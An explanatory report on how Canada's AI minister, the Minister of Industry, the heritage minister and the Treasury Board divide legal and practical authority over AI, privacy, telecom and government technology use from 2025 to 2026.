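# How Canada's AI Minister, Minister of Industry and Treasury Board Divide Responsibility for AI, Digital and Telecom Policy

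## How a minister without a department gets staff, money and legal authority

Canada has had a Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation since 13 May 2025, when Prime Minister Mark Carney announced his post-election cabinet. Evan Solomon, a former journalist and first-time member of Parliament, took the post and still holds it. He has no department of his own. He relies on officials of Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), legally named the Department of Industry, which already has a principal minister, Mélanie Joly. The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that approves detailed spending and sets management rules for the federal government, also has authority, mostly over how the government itself uses AI. Who decides what on AI, digital and telecom policy depends partly on law and partly on how these ministers work together. The legal division is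 easier to determine, and it gives Solomon little authority.

### The cabinet of May 2025

Before Canada had an AI minister, AI fell largely under the industry portfolio, according to CFJC Today's *Former journalist Evan Solomon named first-ever federal AI minister* (2025). In the year to March 2025, the industry department (ISED) received more access-to-information requests about AI than about any other subject, according to its *2024–2025 Annual Report on the Access to Information Act* (2025). AI accounted for 150 of the 1,481 requests, and telecommunications was second with 106.

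BetaKit's *Mélanie Joly, Evan Solomon to run newly split Industry and Innovation portfolios* described the change as a split of the old innovation, science and industry post. Joly became Minister of Industry and Solomon took AI and digital innovation, according to the cabinet list from the Prime Minister's Office. Joly also took charge of the regional development agency for Quebec, and Solomon took charge of the one for southern Ontario.

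Science no longer appears in any of the titles, but Joly evidently kept responsibility for it. In October 2026, her parliamentary secretary announced more than $813 million for research on her behalf (Tri-agency Institutional Programs Secretariat, *Government of Canada announces major investment in Canadian researchers and research institutions*, 2026). Telecommunications was not in the old title, but the statutes leave it with the Minister of Industry.

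Both ministers were still in place in late 2026. ISED's *Government of Canada to make announcement on AI compute* (2026), issued on 25 November, uses the title Solomon received in May 2025, and ISED's *Media advisory* (2026), issued on 4 December, uses the title Joly received that same month.

In Canada, a minister is a politician, usually a member of Parliament, whom the Governor General appoints on the Prime Minister's advice. Most ministers preside over a department, a body of public servants that Parliament has set up by statute. A deputy minister, who is a senior public servant and not a politician, runs the department under its minister. When cabinet takes a formal decision, the Governor General makes an order in council on its advice. Lawyers call the Governor General acting in this way the "Governor in Council", but in practice cabinet decides. An order in council can move staff or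 duties from one minister to another without a vote in Parliament, usually because Parliament has already passed a law that allows it.

Prime Minister Carney's mandate letter, his written instructions to ministers, does not divide files among them. His predecessor, Justin Trudeau, wrote lengthy directions to each minister. Carney wrote one letter to all 28, which The Hill Times' *Carney benches Trudeau's 'Hallmark card' mandate letter format* called short and broad. The text, which the Office of the Prime Minister (2025) released on 21 May, sets out seven priorities, and AI is not among them. The preamble mentions AI twice, once as a source of new careers and once as something the government must deploy "at scale" to become more productive. Carney asked ministers to work out for themselves how they could contribute, and they came back with their own proposals, according to Policy Options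 (2025). Any division of work that Joly and Solomon agreed on at that stage is not in the letter.

### What the Salaries Act provides

The legal basis for Solomon's support is section 5 of Canada's *Salaries Act* (1985). Since 2018, this section has let cabinet designate an existing department to support a minister who has none. The Act mostly sets the pay of ministers and lieutenant governors, and subsection 4.1(3) lists the ministerial offices that carry a salary.

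Section 5 applies only to ministers who hold the offices in paragraphs (z.4) to (z.9) of the list. Four of these offices are named: La Francophonie, Science, Small Business and Tourism, and Sport and Persons with Disabilities. Paragraph (z.9) covers "three additional ministers appointed by commission under the Great Seal" (a commission is the formal document of appointment). No paragraph mentions AI. Cabinet used section 5 for Solomon, and he holds none of the four named offices, so he must hold one of the three untitled ones. By the same reasoning, Eleanor Olszewski, the Minister of Emergency Management and Community Resilience, holds another.

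Carney needed no legislation to create an AI minister, and a future prime minister could likewise abolish the job or give the place to a minister with a different portfolio.

Under subsection 5(2) of the Salaries Act, a minister with a designation under subsection 5(1) "may use the services and facilities" of the department and may delegate "any of the minister's powers, duties or functions" to its officers or employees. Solomon can therefore ask ISED's officials for advice, drafting and program work, and have them act in his name.

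Neither effect gives Solomon control of the department. The right to use ISED's services does not let him set its budget, reorganise it or settle a dispute over which minister's work its staff do first. He can delegate to officials only the powers he already has, and delegating gives him no new ones.

Cabinet used the general form of designation, which does not list the subjects Solomon is responsible for. The two ministers can therefore rearrange their work without going back to cabinet for a new order, but it is much harder for a company or a member of Parliament to find out which of them is responsible for a decision. Cabinet could instead have used subsection 5(3), which lets it designate a department to support a minister in "particular responsibilities". The order must specify those responsibilities, and the minister must use that department for them. Cabinet would then have had to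 list at least some of Solomon's responsibilities, such as AI research funding or privacy legislation.

### Two orders in seven weeks

Cabinet made the first designation on the day Solomon took office. *Order Designating the Department of Industry and the Department of Canadian Heritage* (2025), published in the Canada Gazette as P.C. 2025-481, gave him the support of both departments. Canadian Heritage is responsible for culture and broadcasting policy.

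Seven weeks later, on 3 July, cabinet repealed that order and replaced it with P.C. 2025-571, published in the Canada Gazette as *Order Designating the Department of Industry to Provide Support to the Minister* (2025). The new order designates only the Department of Industry (ISED), so Solomon lost his formal right to call on Heritage's staff. He can still ask the heritage minister for help, as any minister can. The rest of the wording is nearly identical to the first order's, and the text contains no explanation for the change. The July order was still in the Government of Canada's consolidated regulations when they were updated in June 2026.

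Cabinet had paired Industry with Heritage before. In December 2019 it designated the two departments to support the Minister of Economic Development and Official Languages, under the Government of Canada's *Order Designating the Department of (1) Canadian Heritage; (2) Industry* (2019). Joly, who held that post and relied on ISED's staff, is now the minister responsible for ISED while a colleague relies on its staff.

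### Where the legal powers are

Joly's position rests on a different kind of law, the Department of Industry Act of 1995, through which Parliament created her department. Under the Act, the Minister of Industry presides over the department and has its "management and direction". The minister's powers cover many subjects, including industry and technology, science, competition, copyright, investment and telecommunications, except where another law assigns them elsewhere. The Act does not list artificial intelligence separately, but "industry and technology in Canada" is broad enough to cover it.

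An Act of Parliament gives Joly a department and a field of responsibility. Solomon has a title from the Prime Minister and uses Joly's department under an order. Neither designation order removes AI from the Minister of Industry's field, so it remains Joly's legal responsibility even though Solomon has the public title.

The designation orders that give Solomon his staff do not give him powers under any particular statute. Neither does any other order on the Government of Canada's list of orders made under the Salaries Act, which in May 2026 showed two in force (Solomon's and Olszewski's) and 18 repealed. The list does not settle whether cabinet has given him such powers, because cabinet can also transfer powers between ministers under the Public Service Rearrangement and Transfer of Duties Act, and an order of that kind would not appear on it.

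ISED's access-to-information report treats the two ministers evenly, listing both among those the department supports, along with the secretaries of state for small business and tourism and for rural development. It also lists two deputy ministers and an associate deputy minister but does not specify whom each works for. The copyright notice at the front gives a better indication of the legal position, because it assigns copyright to the King "as represented by the Minister of Industry".

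### Paying for an AI project

The Financial Administration Act, the main statute on federal money, assigns the key steps in making a grant to the "appropriate Minister". For a department such as ISED, that is the minister who presides over it. So if ISED gives an AI company a grant from its own budget, Joly is responsible for those steps, even if Solomon championed the project and will announce it.

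The payment would go roughly like this:

1. Parliament votes money to the Department of Industry for grants and contributions, and the program obtains whatever Treasury Board approval it needs.
2. Someone with authority over the program chooses the company and approves the grant.
3. Under section 34 of the Act, the deputy minister or another person whom the appropriate Minister has authorised certifies that the company is eligible for the payment or entitled to it.
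4. Under section 33, the appropriate Minister, or a person with that minister's written authority, requisitions the payment. The requisition must be a lawful charge on the money Parliament voted and must not exceed what is left of it.

Officials normally sign at steps 3 and 4, under standing authority from their minister. Subsection 5(5) of the Salaries Act allows Joly to delegate her own powers under sections 33 and 34 to Solomon instead, because ISED is his designated department. She may delegate some minor powers over debts to the Crown as well. The Library of Parliament's *Bill C-24* (Groves, 2016) describes these as setting off a debt against money the government owes, charging interest, and declaring a sum too small to collect. She may also delegate the power to write off debts.

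The subsection covers payment but not step 2, the choice of who gets the money, which requires some other authority. It does not make Solomon the appropriate Minister or give him a budget. Even with a full delegation, he would be signing for money that Parliament had voted to Joly's department. Joly can also decline to delegate, because the wording is "may".

Purchasing works similarly. If the minister of public works has delegated buying powers to Joly, she can pass them on to Solomon under subsection 5(6).

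Neither of Solomon's designation orders delegates financial authority to him, and section 5 does not require Joly to publish a delegation. People outside government therefore cannot tell from the orders alone whether he can sign for any of ISED's spending. This may matter less than it seems, because ministers rarely handle such paperwork in person. It would matter if Joly did not want to fund something Solomon wanted, because nothing in section 5 would let him requisition the money over her objection.

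### Is such a minister a junior minister?

Section 5 came out of an argument about the status of ministers without departments. In November 2015, Trudeau's new government appointed five ministers under the Ministries and Ministers of State Act. Groves explains that section 11 of that Act provides for a minister of state who has no ministry and whose role is "to assist" another minister. Orders assigned Kirsty Duncan, the Minister of Science, and Bardish Chagger, the Minister of Small Business and Tourism, to assist the Minister of Industry. Reporters soon noticed that all five were women and that none was formally a full minister.

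The government responded by introducing Bill C-24 in September 2016, and Parliament passed it in June 2018 as *An Act to amend the Salaries Act* (2018). The bill added eight offices to the salaries list, five that already existed and three with no title, and created section 5 so that existing departments could support the ministers who hold them. It also removed six regional development posts, so the maximum size of cabinet rose from 35 to 37.

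The bill changed the source of funding for ministers' salaries but not the amount. Ian McCowan, a senior official at the Privy Council Office, told a committee that all the ministers had earned the same salary "since day one", according to testimony on openparliament.ca.

Opposition members objected that the five were still junior ministers because they assisted other ministers, reported to them, and could not take a proposal to cabinet unless a senior minister sponsored it. In their view, the bill covered up a mistake and gave the five an undeserved raise.

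At third reading, in a speech recorded on openparliament.ca, a government member replied that this fairly described how earlier prime ministers had used ministers of state, but not how Trudeau did. The member said Trudeau wanted a single tier, in which every minister led files and answered for them directly. As evidence, the member cited ministers' statutory responsibilities, including the science minister's for two federal research councils and the Canada Foundation for Innovation, and the small business minister's for the Canada Small Business Financing Act.

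Once the bill was law, cabinet could replace "assist" with "support". In July 2018, it designated the Department of Industry to support the Minister of Science. The order in the Canada Gazette, *Order designating the Department of Industry to provide support to the Minister* (2018), has almost the same wording as Solomon's. Cabinet also designated the department to support the Minister of Small Business and Tourism.

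Carney has since brought the second tier back. His ten secretaries of state are ministers of state with a different title. On the day Solomon took office, cabinet assigned Adam van Koeverden to assist the Minister of Canadian Heritage, in an order published in the Canada Gazette as *Minister of State (Sport) to Assist the Minister of Canadian Heritage* (2025). Solomon's orders contain no wording about assisting another minister. The Logic remarked at the time that Solomon became a full minister despite the new junior tier. CP24 (2025) put the supplement to a member's salary at $99,900 for a minister and $74,700 for a secretary of state.

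Solomon sits in cabinet in his own right, not as Joly's assistant. The old complaint about needing a senior sponsor applied to ministers of state. A minister who borrows a department can still be influential. One of the repealed orders designated the Privy Council Office, the Prime Minister's own department, to support Chrystia Freeland when she was Deputy Prime Minister and Minister of Intergovernmental Affairs, and her influence did not depend on having a department of her own.

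When the government defended Bill C-24, its best evidence that the science and small business ministers were full ministers was that they were responsible for their own statutes and agencies. Solomon only partly meets that standard, because he has an agency but the designation orders give him no statute.

### FedDev Ontario

The agency is the Federal Economic Development Agency for Southern Ontario, or FedDev Ontario, one of seven regional bodies through which the federal government supports local economies. BetaKit reported that the innovation minister briefly oversaw these agencies after Carney's first shuffle in March 2025, before Carney divided them among several ministers. During the debate on Bill C-24, the government anticipated that a minister in one of the untitled ministerial positions might oversee a regional agency, as Solomon does.

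The AI minister is the only minister responsible for FedDev Ontario, which funds businesses and non-profit organisations, largely through contributions that companies must repay. In recent years the agency has spent a few hundred million dollars annually, some of it on AI. The 2024 federal budget set aside $200 million over five years for the regional agencies, including FedDev Ontario, to help AI start-ups reach the market and other firms adopt the technology. FedDev Ontario's territory includes Toronto and Waterloo, so it has many AI companies to fund.

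FedDev Ontario is still a small instrument of national AI policy. It cannot spend in Montreal or Edmonton, both major centres of AI research, and it has no power to regulate anyone. Its money also has to serve manufacturers and small firms with no connection to AI. The Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy, the federal plan for AI computing capacity, is worth $2 billion, several times what the agency spends in a year, and its main programs are at ISED. Solomon has to work through ISED, the department he shares with Joly, to carry out a plan of that size.

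## What ministers have done on AI, privacy and telecom since 2025

Joly has handled telecom since May 2025. Solomon has spoken for the government on AI and introduced a privacy bill. Marc Miller, the Minister of Canadian Identity and Culture, leads a separate online safety bill that also covers AI chatbots. Prime Minister Carney launched the national AI strategy himself.

| Date | File | Who acted | Legal basis |
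|---|---|---|---|
| 29 May 2025 | Telecom companies' AI infrastructure | Joly and Solomon | None (public statement) |
| June 2025 | Telecom cybersecurity | Public safety minister introduced the bill; Joly has spoken on its telecom powers | Bill C-8 |
| 6 August 2025 | Wholesale internet rules | Joly announced; cabinet decided | Telecommunications Act, s. 12(1) |
| 16 January 2026 | Unused spectrum | Joly | Radiocommunication Act |
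| April 2026 | Wholesale internet rules, second challenge | Joly recommended; cabinet decided | Telecommunications Act, s. 12(1) |
| 4 June 2026 | National AI strategy | Carney launched; Solomon promoted | None (policy document) |
| 10 June 2026 | Online safety | Miller | Bill C-34 |
| 15 June 2026 | Private-sector privacy | Solomon | Bill C-36 |
| September 2026 | Data centre framework | Federal government released; Solomon spoke about it | None (voluntary) |
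| Fall 2026 | Choice of supercomputer builder | Solomon promised an announcement | ISED spending program |

These names come mostly from news releases, bills and a cabinet order, which show who answered publicly for a decision and, in some cases, who had the legal power to make it. Ministers discuss proposals in private, so these documents cannot show whose view prevailed. Solomon may have influenced a telecom decision, or Joly the AI strategy, without any public record of it.

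### Telecom

The biggest telecom dispute has been over wholesale internet access. The CRTC, the independent telecom regulator, makes the owners of large networks sell access to competitors at regulated rates, so companies can offer home internet where they have no lines. In August 2024 it expanded these rules, which cover fibre lines to homes. It also let the three largest companies (Bell, Rogers and Telus) buy access outside their traditional territories. Eastlink, Cogeco, SaskTel and an association of competing network operators asked cabinet to bar the three from doing so.

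On 6 August 2025, a week before cabinet's deadline to act, Joly announced that the government would not change the rules. The Government of Canada's *Statement from Minister Joly on the government’s decision* (2025) explains that she expected more competition and lower prices. She also stressed that the CRTC was independent and had considered more than 300 public submissions.

Companies had also asked the CRTC to review its own decision, and it refused in June 2025. Because that refusal was a new decision, cabinet could review it. Opponents filed a second round of petitions in September 2025, this time including one from Rogers. Cabinet rejected them all in April 2026.

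The April order describes cabinet's power to review CRTC decisions (Government of Canada, *Governor in Council’s decision to uphold the Canadian Radio-television and Telecommunications Commission’s decision*). Under subsection 12(1) of the Telecommunications Act, cabinet has one year after a decision to change it, cancel it or send all or part of it back for reconsideration. Cabinet can do this on its own initiative or in response to a petition filed within 90 days.

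The Minister of Industry manages the petition process. Joly published notice of the petitions in October 2025 and gave the provinces a chance to consult her. Cabinet then acted "on the recommendation of the Minister of Industry", who could not have overturned the CRTC's decision alone. Solomon's only formal role was as a member of cabinet.

Cabinet can also steer the CRTC in advance. In February 2023, cabinet issued a policy direction that included instructions on competition in home internet service. When cabinet left the rules in place in its April order, one reason it gave was that they were consistent with this direction.

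Joly has more personal power over spectrum, the radio frequencies that mobile phones and wireless internet use. As Minister of Industry, she issues spectrum licences and sets their conditions under the Radiocommunication Act, without needing a CRTC ruling or a cabinet order.

On 16 January 2026 she used this authority to open frequencies that licence holders have left unused in rural and remote areas. Indigenous applicants were to have 12 months of exclusive access from spring 2026, first come, first served, before others could apply in 2027. The frequencies can carry mobile service and home internet, and mines and farms can use them too. The Government of Canada's release also quotes the secretary of state for rural development and the minister of Crown-Indigenous relations, but not Solomon.

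Bill C-8, which Public Safety Minister Gary Anandasangaree introduced in June 2025, would add powers over telecom security. As introduced, the bill would let cabinet ban a supplier's equipment from Canadian networks. The Minister of Industry, after consulting the public safety minister, could order telecom companies to take other security measures. The companies worried about the cost, but Joly said they should not expect the government to reimburse them, according to The Wire Report's *‘That’s the cost of doing business’*. The AI minister has no role in making these orders.

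On 29 May 2025, two weeks after taking office, Solomon joined Joly in a statement welcoming plans by Bell and Telus to build infrastructure for AI. The Government of Canada statement contains no new funding or legal decision, but it shows where the two ministers' work overlaps. A telecom company that builds a data centre is still a network owner subject to the laws Joly administers, and it also supplies computing power that Solomon wants Canada to have. The ministers also promised to keep supporting investment in affordable telecom service, which is in Joly's portfolio.

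The contact details on the statement are a small sign of how new the arrangement was. Solomon's press secretary had an email address at FedDev Ontario, the minister's regional agency, and Joly's press secretary still had a foreign ministry address. By June 2026, Solomon's communications director was using an ISED address.

### The AI strategy and the programs under it

Prime Minister Carney launched *AI for All*, Canada's national AI strategy, on 4 June 2026. Solomon promoted it in Montréal the next day, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Minister Solomon highlights Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026). The department, which Solomon shares with Joly, also published the strategy, so it provided at least some of the staff work.

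The strategy's safety promises include new privacy and online safety laws, stronger national capacity for AI safety and better security for government systems. It does not promise a general AI law. The previous government had tried to pass one, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, as part of Bill C-27, which died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. The law firm Fasken's *Bill C-36* says that critics widely attacked both the AI portion and the decision to attach it to privacy reform, and that this slowed all of Bill C-27.

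**The public supercomputer.** The government is holding a competition to choose an organisation to build a supercomputer for public use. The project is part of the federal compute strategy. ISED staffs and funds it, and Joly answers for ISED's officials and budget. Solomon has represented the project publicly. On 16 September, at the ALL IN AI conference in Montréal, he said the government would name the builder "early this fall", according to BetaKit's *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator “with teeth”* (2026). On 25 November ISED gave notice, under Solomon's title, of an announcement on AI compute. There is no public sign that Joly and Solomon have disagreed over the supercomputer.

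Earlier in September, the federal government released a framework of guidelines for companies that build data centres, and OpenAI and Anthropic signed on. BetaKit noted that the framework asks companies to develop responsibly but does not compel them to. Solomon said that provincial regulators could make rules with "more legislative teeth".

He had a point, because provinces control most decisions about electricity supply and land use. A voluntary framework also suits a minister without his own statute, since it needs no new legal power and little money. But it gives the federal government no penalty to impose if a company signs and then ignores the guidelines.

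Solomon inherited the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which the Trudeau government set up within ISED, the industry department, in November 2024, before his job existed. The government gave it $50 million over five years to study the risks of advanced AI, and split the research between the National Research Council and CIFAR, a research charity. The institute has no power to order a company to change or withdraw a model.

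**Copyright.** The strategy does not address copyright, including whether AI developers may train models on books, music and journalism without permission. The Minister of Industry is responsible for the Copyright Act, and Canadian Heritage shares the policy work because it looks after the cultural industries. Any change would therefore be mainly up to Joly and Miller. Solomon has an interest in the outcome but no formal role.

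### Bill C-34: Miller's online safety bill

The government plans no general AI law and has instead divided new AI rules between two bills, as Fasken points out. Bill C-34 covers chatbots, and Bill C-36 covers automated decisions that use personal information. Solomon sponsors only C-36. The heritage minister sponsors C-34, which regulates AI products more directly.

Miller introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026, and Canadian Heritage issued the government's announcement. *Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026) would require companies that run large chatbots to reduce the risk that a chatbot gives users harmful content, make sure someone or something intervenes when a user is in crisis, and submit a digital safety plan to a new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission. Social media companies would have similar duties, including providing tools for blocking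 other users and flagging harmful content.

Cabinet would set by regulation how many users a chatbot needs before the law applies to it. It could also apply the law to a smaller chatbot if satisfied that the service posed "a significant risk of harm to individuals in Canada". The commission would write most of the other regulations, after publishing drafts for comment. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, counts roughly 50 key decisions that the bill leaves to cabinet and the commission (Geist (2026), in *Regulator First, Rules Later*).

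The most contested part is a ban on social media accounts for children under 16. A service could win an exemption once the commission approved its safety plan. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) explains that the ban could take effect before the commission is ready to approve any plans. Emily Laidlaw of the University of Calgary advised MPs to delay the ban until the commission can review them. The ban would also require companies to check adults' ages, and they might need photo identification or a face scan from users who look close to 16.

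Conservatives on the committee object to the bill's definition of hate content. They want the stricter wording of the criminal law, partly because companies facing large fines might remove lawful speech to be safe. The government replies that the bill sends nobody to jail and does not require companies to remove hate speech.

Miller will have a large say in how these disputes end, because the Liberals have a majority. He told the heritage committee on 1 December that he was open to amendments. One possible amendment would add video game platforms, which he had deliberately left out in June (Collins, 2026, *Miller considering amending C-34 to include video game platforms*).

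### Bill C-36: Solomon's privacy bill

Solomon introduced C-36 on 15 June, five days after Miller's bill. C-36, *An Act to enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026), identifies Solomon as AI minister, and ISED issued the news release. C-36 is the government's third attempt since 2020 to replace the main federal law on how companies handle personal information.

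For AI, the most important provisions concern automated decisions. If a company uses software to make a decision, prediction or recommendation that could have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone, that person could ask for an explanation. This would apply, for example, to a bank that used AI to refuse a loan. The company would have to disclose the type and source of the personal information it used and the main factors involved, according to the law firm Gowling WLG. The person could also put their case in writing to an employee able to review the decision.

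The bill would help AI developers in some ways. It would broaden the exceptions to the consent requirement, including for training models on publicly accessible information, as Fasken explains. A company could also use or disclose personal information without consent for a "legitimate interest", but only after assessing the effects on privacy.

C-36 would take enforcement away from the Privacy Commissioner, who is independent of cabinet, and give it to the commission that C-34 creates. A complaint would go through these stages:

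1. A new Privacy and Consumer Data Commissioner, who would be one of the commission's members, investigates the complaint.
2. If the commissioner finds a violation, they issue a notice that can propose an order and a penalty.
3. The company or the person who complained can ask the full commission to review the notice.
4. Either side can then appeal to the Federal Court.

No minister makes a decision at any of these stages. The commission could impose penalties of up to $10 million or 3% of a company's global revenue, whichever is greater. The most serious offences carry fines of up to $25 million or 5%, but those require a prosecution. Solomon told the ALL IN conference that the regulator could hold companies to account with "billions of dollars in fines". A 3% penalty reaches $1 billion only if a company has global revenue of about $33 billion, so he can only have meant the largest technology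 companies.

### Which minister the regulator would answer to

C-34 lets cabinet choose the minister for the new commission. Section 3 of the part that creates the commission allows cabinet to designate "any member of the King's Privy Council for Canada", which in practice means any minister, so it could pick Evan Solomon, Miller or somebody else. Section 13 of the proposed Digital Safety Act provides for a minister for the online safety rules in the same way, so cabinet could choose a different person for each role. OpenMedia's *Fix Bill C-36*, a campaign by a Canadian digital rights group, however, describes the commission as a body "that reports directly to AI Minister Evan Solomon".

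Fasken says the commission under C-36 reports through "the responsible Minister" but does not name one. Solomon is a plausible choice because he introduced the privacy bill, but sponsoring a bill does not put a minister in charge of the resulting law. OpenMedia may be right, but cabinet would first have to designate the minister.

The designated minister would have some influence over the commission but little direct control. Under C-34, the minister could direct the commission to study whether particular online services pose a significant risk to children, a step towards regulating those services. The minister would also have to arrange reviews of the law. Under C-36, the commission would consult the minister when writing guidance on enforcement. Cabinet as a whole would appoint the commission's members for terms of up to five years and could remove them only for cause.

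Solomon's privacy bill, C-36, cannot work as designed unless Miller's bill, C-34, passes. C-36 would add privacy to the work of the Digital Safety Commission proposed in C-34 and rename it as the Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission, according to the Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-36* (2026). Solomon would have to find another regulator if Parliament rejected C-34, and he might have to amend C-36 if MPs changed the commission's structure.

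The cost of setting up the commission would also depend on the budget. Collins reported in November that the 2026 budget put the cost of the online safety regulator at $176 million over five years. C-34 would let cabinet charge regulated companies to recover some or all of the commission's online safety costs.

Neither bill had become law by early December 2026. On 21 October, MPs began debating C-34 at second reading, when they vote on a bill's general principle. *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026) reports that by early November the bill was before the heritage committee, which planned at least 16 hours of hearings from the week of 16 November. MediaPolicy.ca reported that on 5 December the committee had one day of public testimony left and expected to turn to amendments in the new year.

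In late August, C-36 was at second reading but MPs had not begun to debate it, according to the Parliament of Canada's *An Act to enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act* (2026). Gowling WLG expected the debate to start in the fall. Whatever progress the bill has made since August, the commission that would enforce it cannot exist until Parliament passes C-34.

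## Who decides how the federal government itself uses AI

A federal department that wants to use AI, for example to help sort benefit claims, follows Treasury Board rules, not Bills C-34 and C-36, which would regulate companies. It gets much of its technology through organisations under Joël Lightbound, the Minister of Government Transformation, Public Works and Procurement. Solomon can press departments to adopt AI, but he cannot order them to, exempt them from the rules or approve the funding.

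### What the Treasury Board controls

The Treasury Board has its own president and a department, the Treasury Board Secretariat, that does its staff work. Shafqat Ali was president when Solomon appeared before the Senate in April 2026. The board limits what Solomon can do through its management rules and its approval of spending.

The rules apply in every department Solomon might want to persuade, and he cannot waive them. Each department's most senior official must make sure it complies. On 30 April 2026, for example, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (2026) changed what departments must report about their purchases and told them to keep complete records. Both requirements apply whether a department is buying an AI tool or office furniture.

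Spending approval usually comes after cabinet has accepted an idea and the finance minister has found the money. If Solomon persuaded cabinet to pay for AI that helps process immigration applications, the immigration minister would sign the submission to the Treasury Board, because the program belongs to that minister's department. The board would examine the costs, the risks and the plan for running the system, and could attach conditions or refuse. Even with cabinet's support, Solomon could have little control over what the department built.

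Departments can pay for small projects out of their existing budgets without going back to the Treasury Board. A trial in one department is therefore much easier to start than a system for the whole government.

### The Directive on Automated Decision-Making

The board's main rule on AI took effect in April 2019, six years before Canada had an AI minister. It is meant to keep automated decisions consistent with administrative law, including transparency and procedural fairness, according to GCWiki's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*. The board issues such directives as a committee rather than through a single minister.

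The government's Chief Information Officer, a senior official at the Secretariat, deals with departments on the details. In the Government of Canada's 2023 *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, that official announced the results of a third review directly to the heads of departments. The board amended the directive again in 2025.

The directive covers administrative decisions, which are official decisions about a particular person or business. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* lists examples such as decisions on benefit applications, entry to Canada, drug approvals and appointments to the public service. Federal employees and people outside the country have the same safeguards as other members of the public. The directive also applies when software does only part of the work, so a department cannot avoid it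 by having an official approve whatever the software recommends.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires a department to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, an online questionnaire about a system and its risks, before putting the system into production. The department must also publish the results and update them when the system changes. The answers place the system at one of four levels, depending on how seriously it could affect people's rights, health or finances and how hard the effects would be to undo. The levels range from I, for brief effects that are easy to reverse, to IV, for permanent ones.

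The directive sets stricter requirements at higher levels. As of 2024, it allowed software to make the final decision at levels I and II but required a human to make it at levels III and IV. A level III system also needed approval from the head of the department, and a level IV system needed approval from the Treasury Board. The AI minister has no part in this process.

Departments fill in the questionnaire themselves, and a department eager to launch a system has some reason to play down the risks. Publishing the answers is a partial check because outsiders can read them and object.

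The directive doesn't cover many common uses of AI, such as using a chatbot to summarise a meeting or draft an email, because they involve no decision about anyone. The Chief Information Officer announced a guide on generative AI for such tools in September 2023, according to the Government of Canada's *Policy on Service and Digital Announcements*. The guide is advice, so departments have more freedom in how they use these tools.

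They still have to follow the board's other rules, including those on official languages. In the April 2026 Senate session, Senator Amina Gerba asked Solomon how the government makes sure its AI tools work as well in French as in English. According to Gerba's account, *Senator Gerba questions the Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation*, he replied that the Treasury Board has rules that ensure the government complies with the Official Languages Act and that systems are available in both languages.

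That only partly answered Gerba's question about quality, because a tool can be available in French and still make more mistakes in French than in English. Solomon did not explain how anyone tests for this, but the chair cut him off before he finished.

### The public service strategy and the AI register

The federal government has two AI strategies. *AI for All* covers the whole country, while the Treasury Board's strategy covers only the public service. The Chief Information Officer notified departments in December 2023 about launching the public service strategy, and Ginette Petitpas Taylor, then the board's president, released it in March 2025, two months before Solomon took office. It runs to 2027 and includes plans for a central team of AI specialists, staff training and more openness about how departments use AI.

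In November 2025, while Ali was President of the Treasury Board, the Secretariat published the first version of a public register of federal AI systems. It listed more than 400 systems at 42 institutions, including some still in development. The register shows the public what the government is using or testing, but a listing does not mean a system has been approved.

### Buying and running the technology

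Lightbound is responsible for Public Services and Procurement Canada, the government's central purchaser, and for Shared Services Canada, which has run data centres, networks and email for other departments. Shared Services Canada officials treated AI inside government as part of his job from the start. In their welcome letter to him in *Ministerial Transition 2025* (2025), they described the organisation as one of the largest buyers of information technology in North America and listed AI and automation among the parts of the government's agenda they expected to work on.

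When a senator asked Solomon what "deploying AI at scale" meant, he mentioned CANChat and GCtranslate, according to the Senate of Canada's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Shared Services Canada built CANChat, a chatbot for public servants. GCtranslate comes from the Translation Bureau, which is part of Lightbound's procurement department.

Lightbound does not control the services. The Canada Revenue Agency still collects taxes and Employment and Social Development Canada runs employment insurance, each under its own minister. Those organisations decide whether AI would help them and are responsible for the results.

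Solomon wants the government to be a major customer for Canadian AI companies. At the Senate session, Senator Colin Deacon said that outside vendors had developed nearly 40% of the government's AI systems. Only 19% of those vendors were Canadian and close to 70% were American. Solomon replied that he was working with Lightbound and Ali to change how the government buys technology. He needs both because Lightbound's organisations handle the large contracts and Ali's committee sets the purchasing rules.

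### The Office of Digital Transformation

The Liberals proposed an Office of Digital Transformation during the spring 2025 election, and that year's federal budget promised to create it. The office would lead "the adoption of AI and other new technologies across government," according to the budget text quoted in Urquhart's *Canada's proposed federal budget prioritizes AI investment initiatives*.

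Carney launched the office on 3 September 2026 under a different name, Digital Transformation Canada, and Lightbound is responsible for it. It is to absorb Shared Services Canada, the Canadian Digital Service (a small team that builds online services) and some functions of the Treasury Board Secretariat and the procurement department, according to the Prime Minister of Canada. Its chief executive is Patrick Pichette, a former chief financial officer of Google. The Canadian Press' *Ottawa taps Wealthsimple's chief tech officer to streamline government services* (2026) reported on 3 December that Diederik van Liere would join as its technology chief.

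The November 2026 budget backs the new organisation with $1 billion over five years for a Government Transformation Fund, which will pay for technology projects (Pringle, 2026, *Feds to spend $1 billion on digital transformation of public service*). That is half the size of the national compute strategy. The government has not explained which projects the fund will support (Osborne, 2026, *Did the budget forget the internet… again?*). The office has a modest early aim, which Lightbound said on 30 November was to make federal websites easier to use (Morrison, 2026, *'Digital transformation' office to make federal sites more user-friendly*).

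The budget also promised a Digital Transformation Canada Act, which, if passed, would give the organisation leading AI adoption in government its own statute. Lightbound is the minister responsible for that organisation.

It is less clear how much authority will leave the Treasury Board. Only "selected functions" of its Secretariat are moving, and the board itself keeps its powers. *Implementing AI in Government* (Governance Matters, 2026) describes the change as putting digital policy and money in one place, which probably overstates it.

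A former leader of the Canadian Digital Service writes in GovInsider's *What it takes for the new Digital Transformation Canada* that important questions remain about which functions will move. Whether the Chief Information Officer's staff move matters most, because they look after the digital rules. If they did, the people drafting the rules would work for the same minister as the people buying and running the systems. Decisions might come faster, but the two groups would be less separate.

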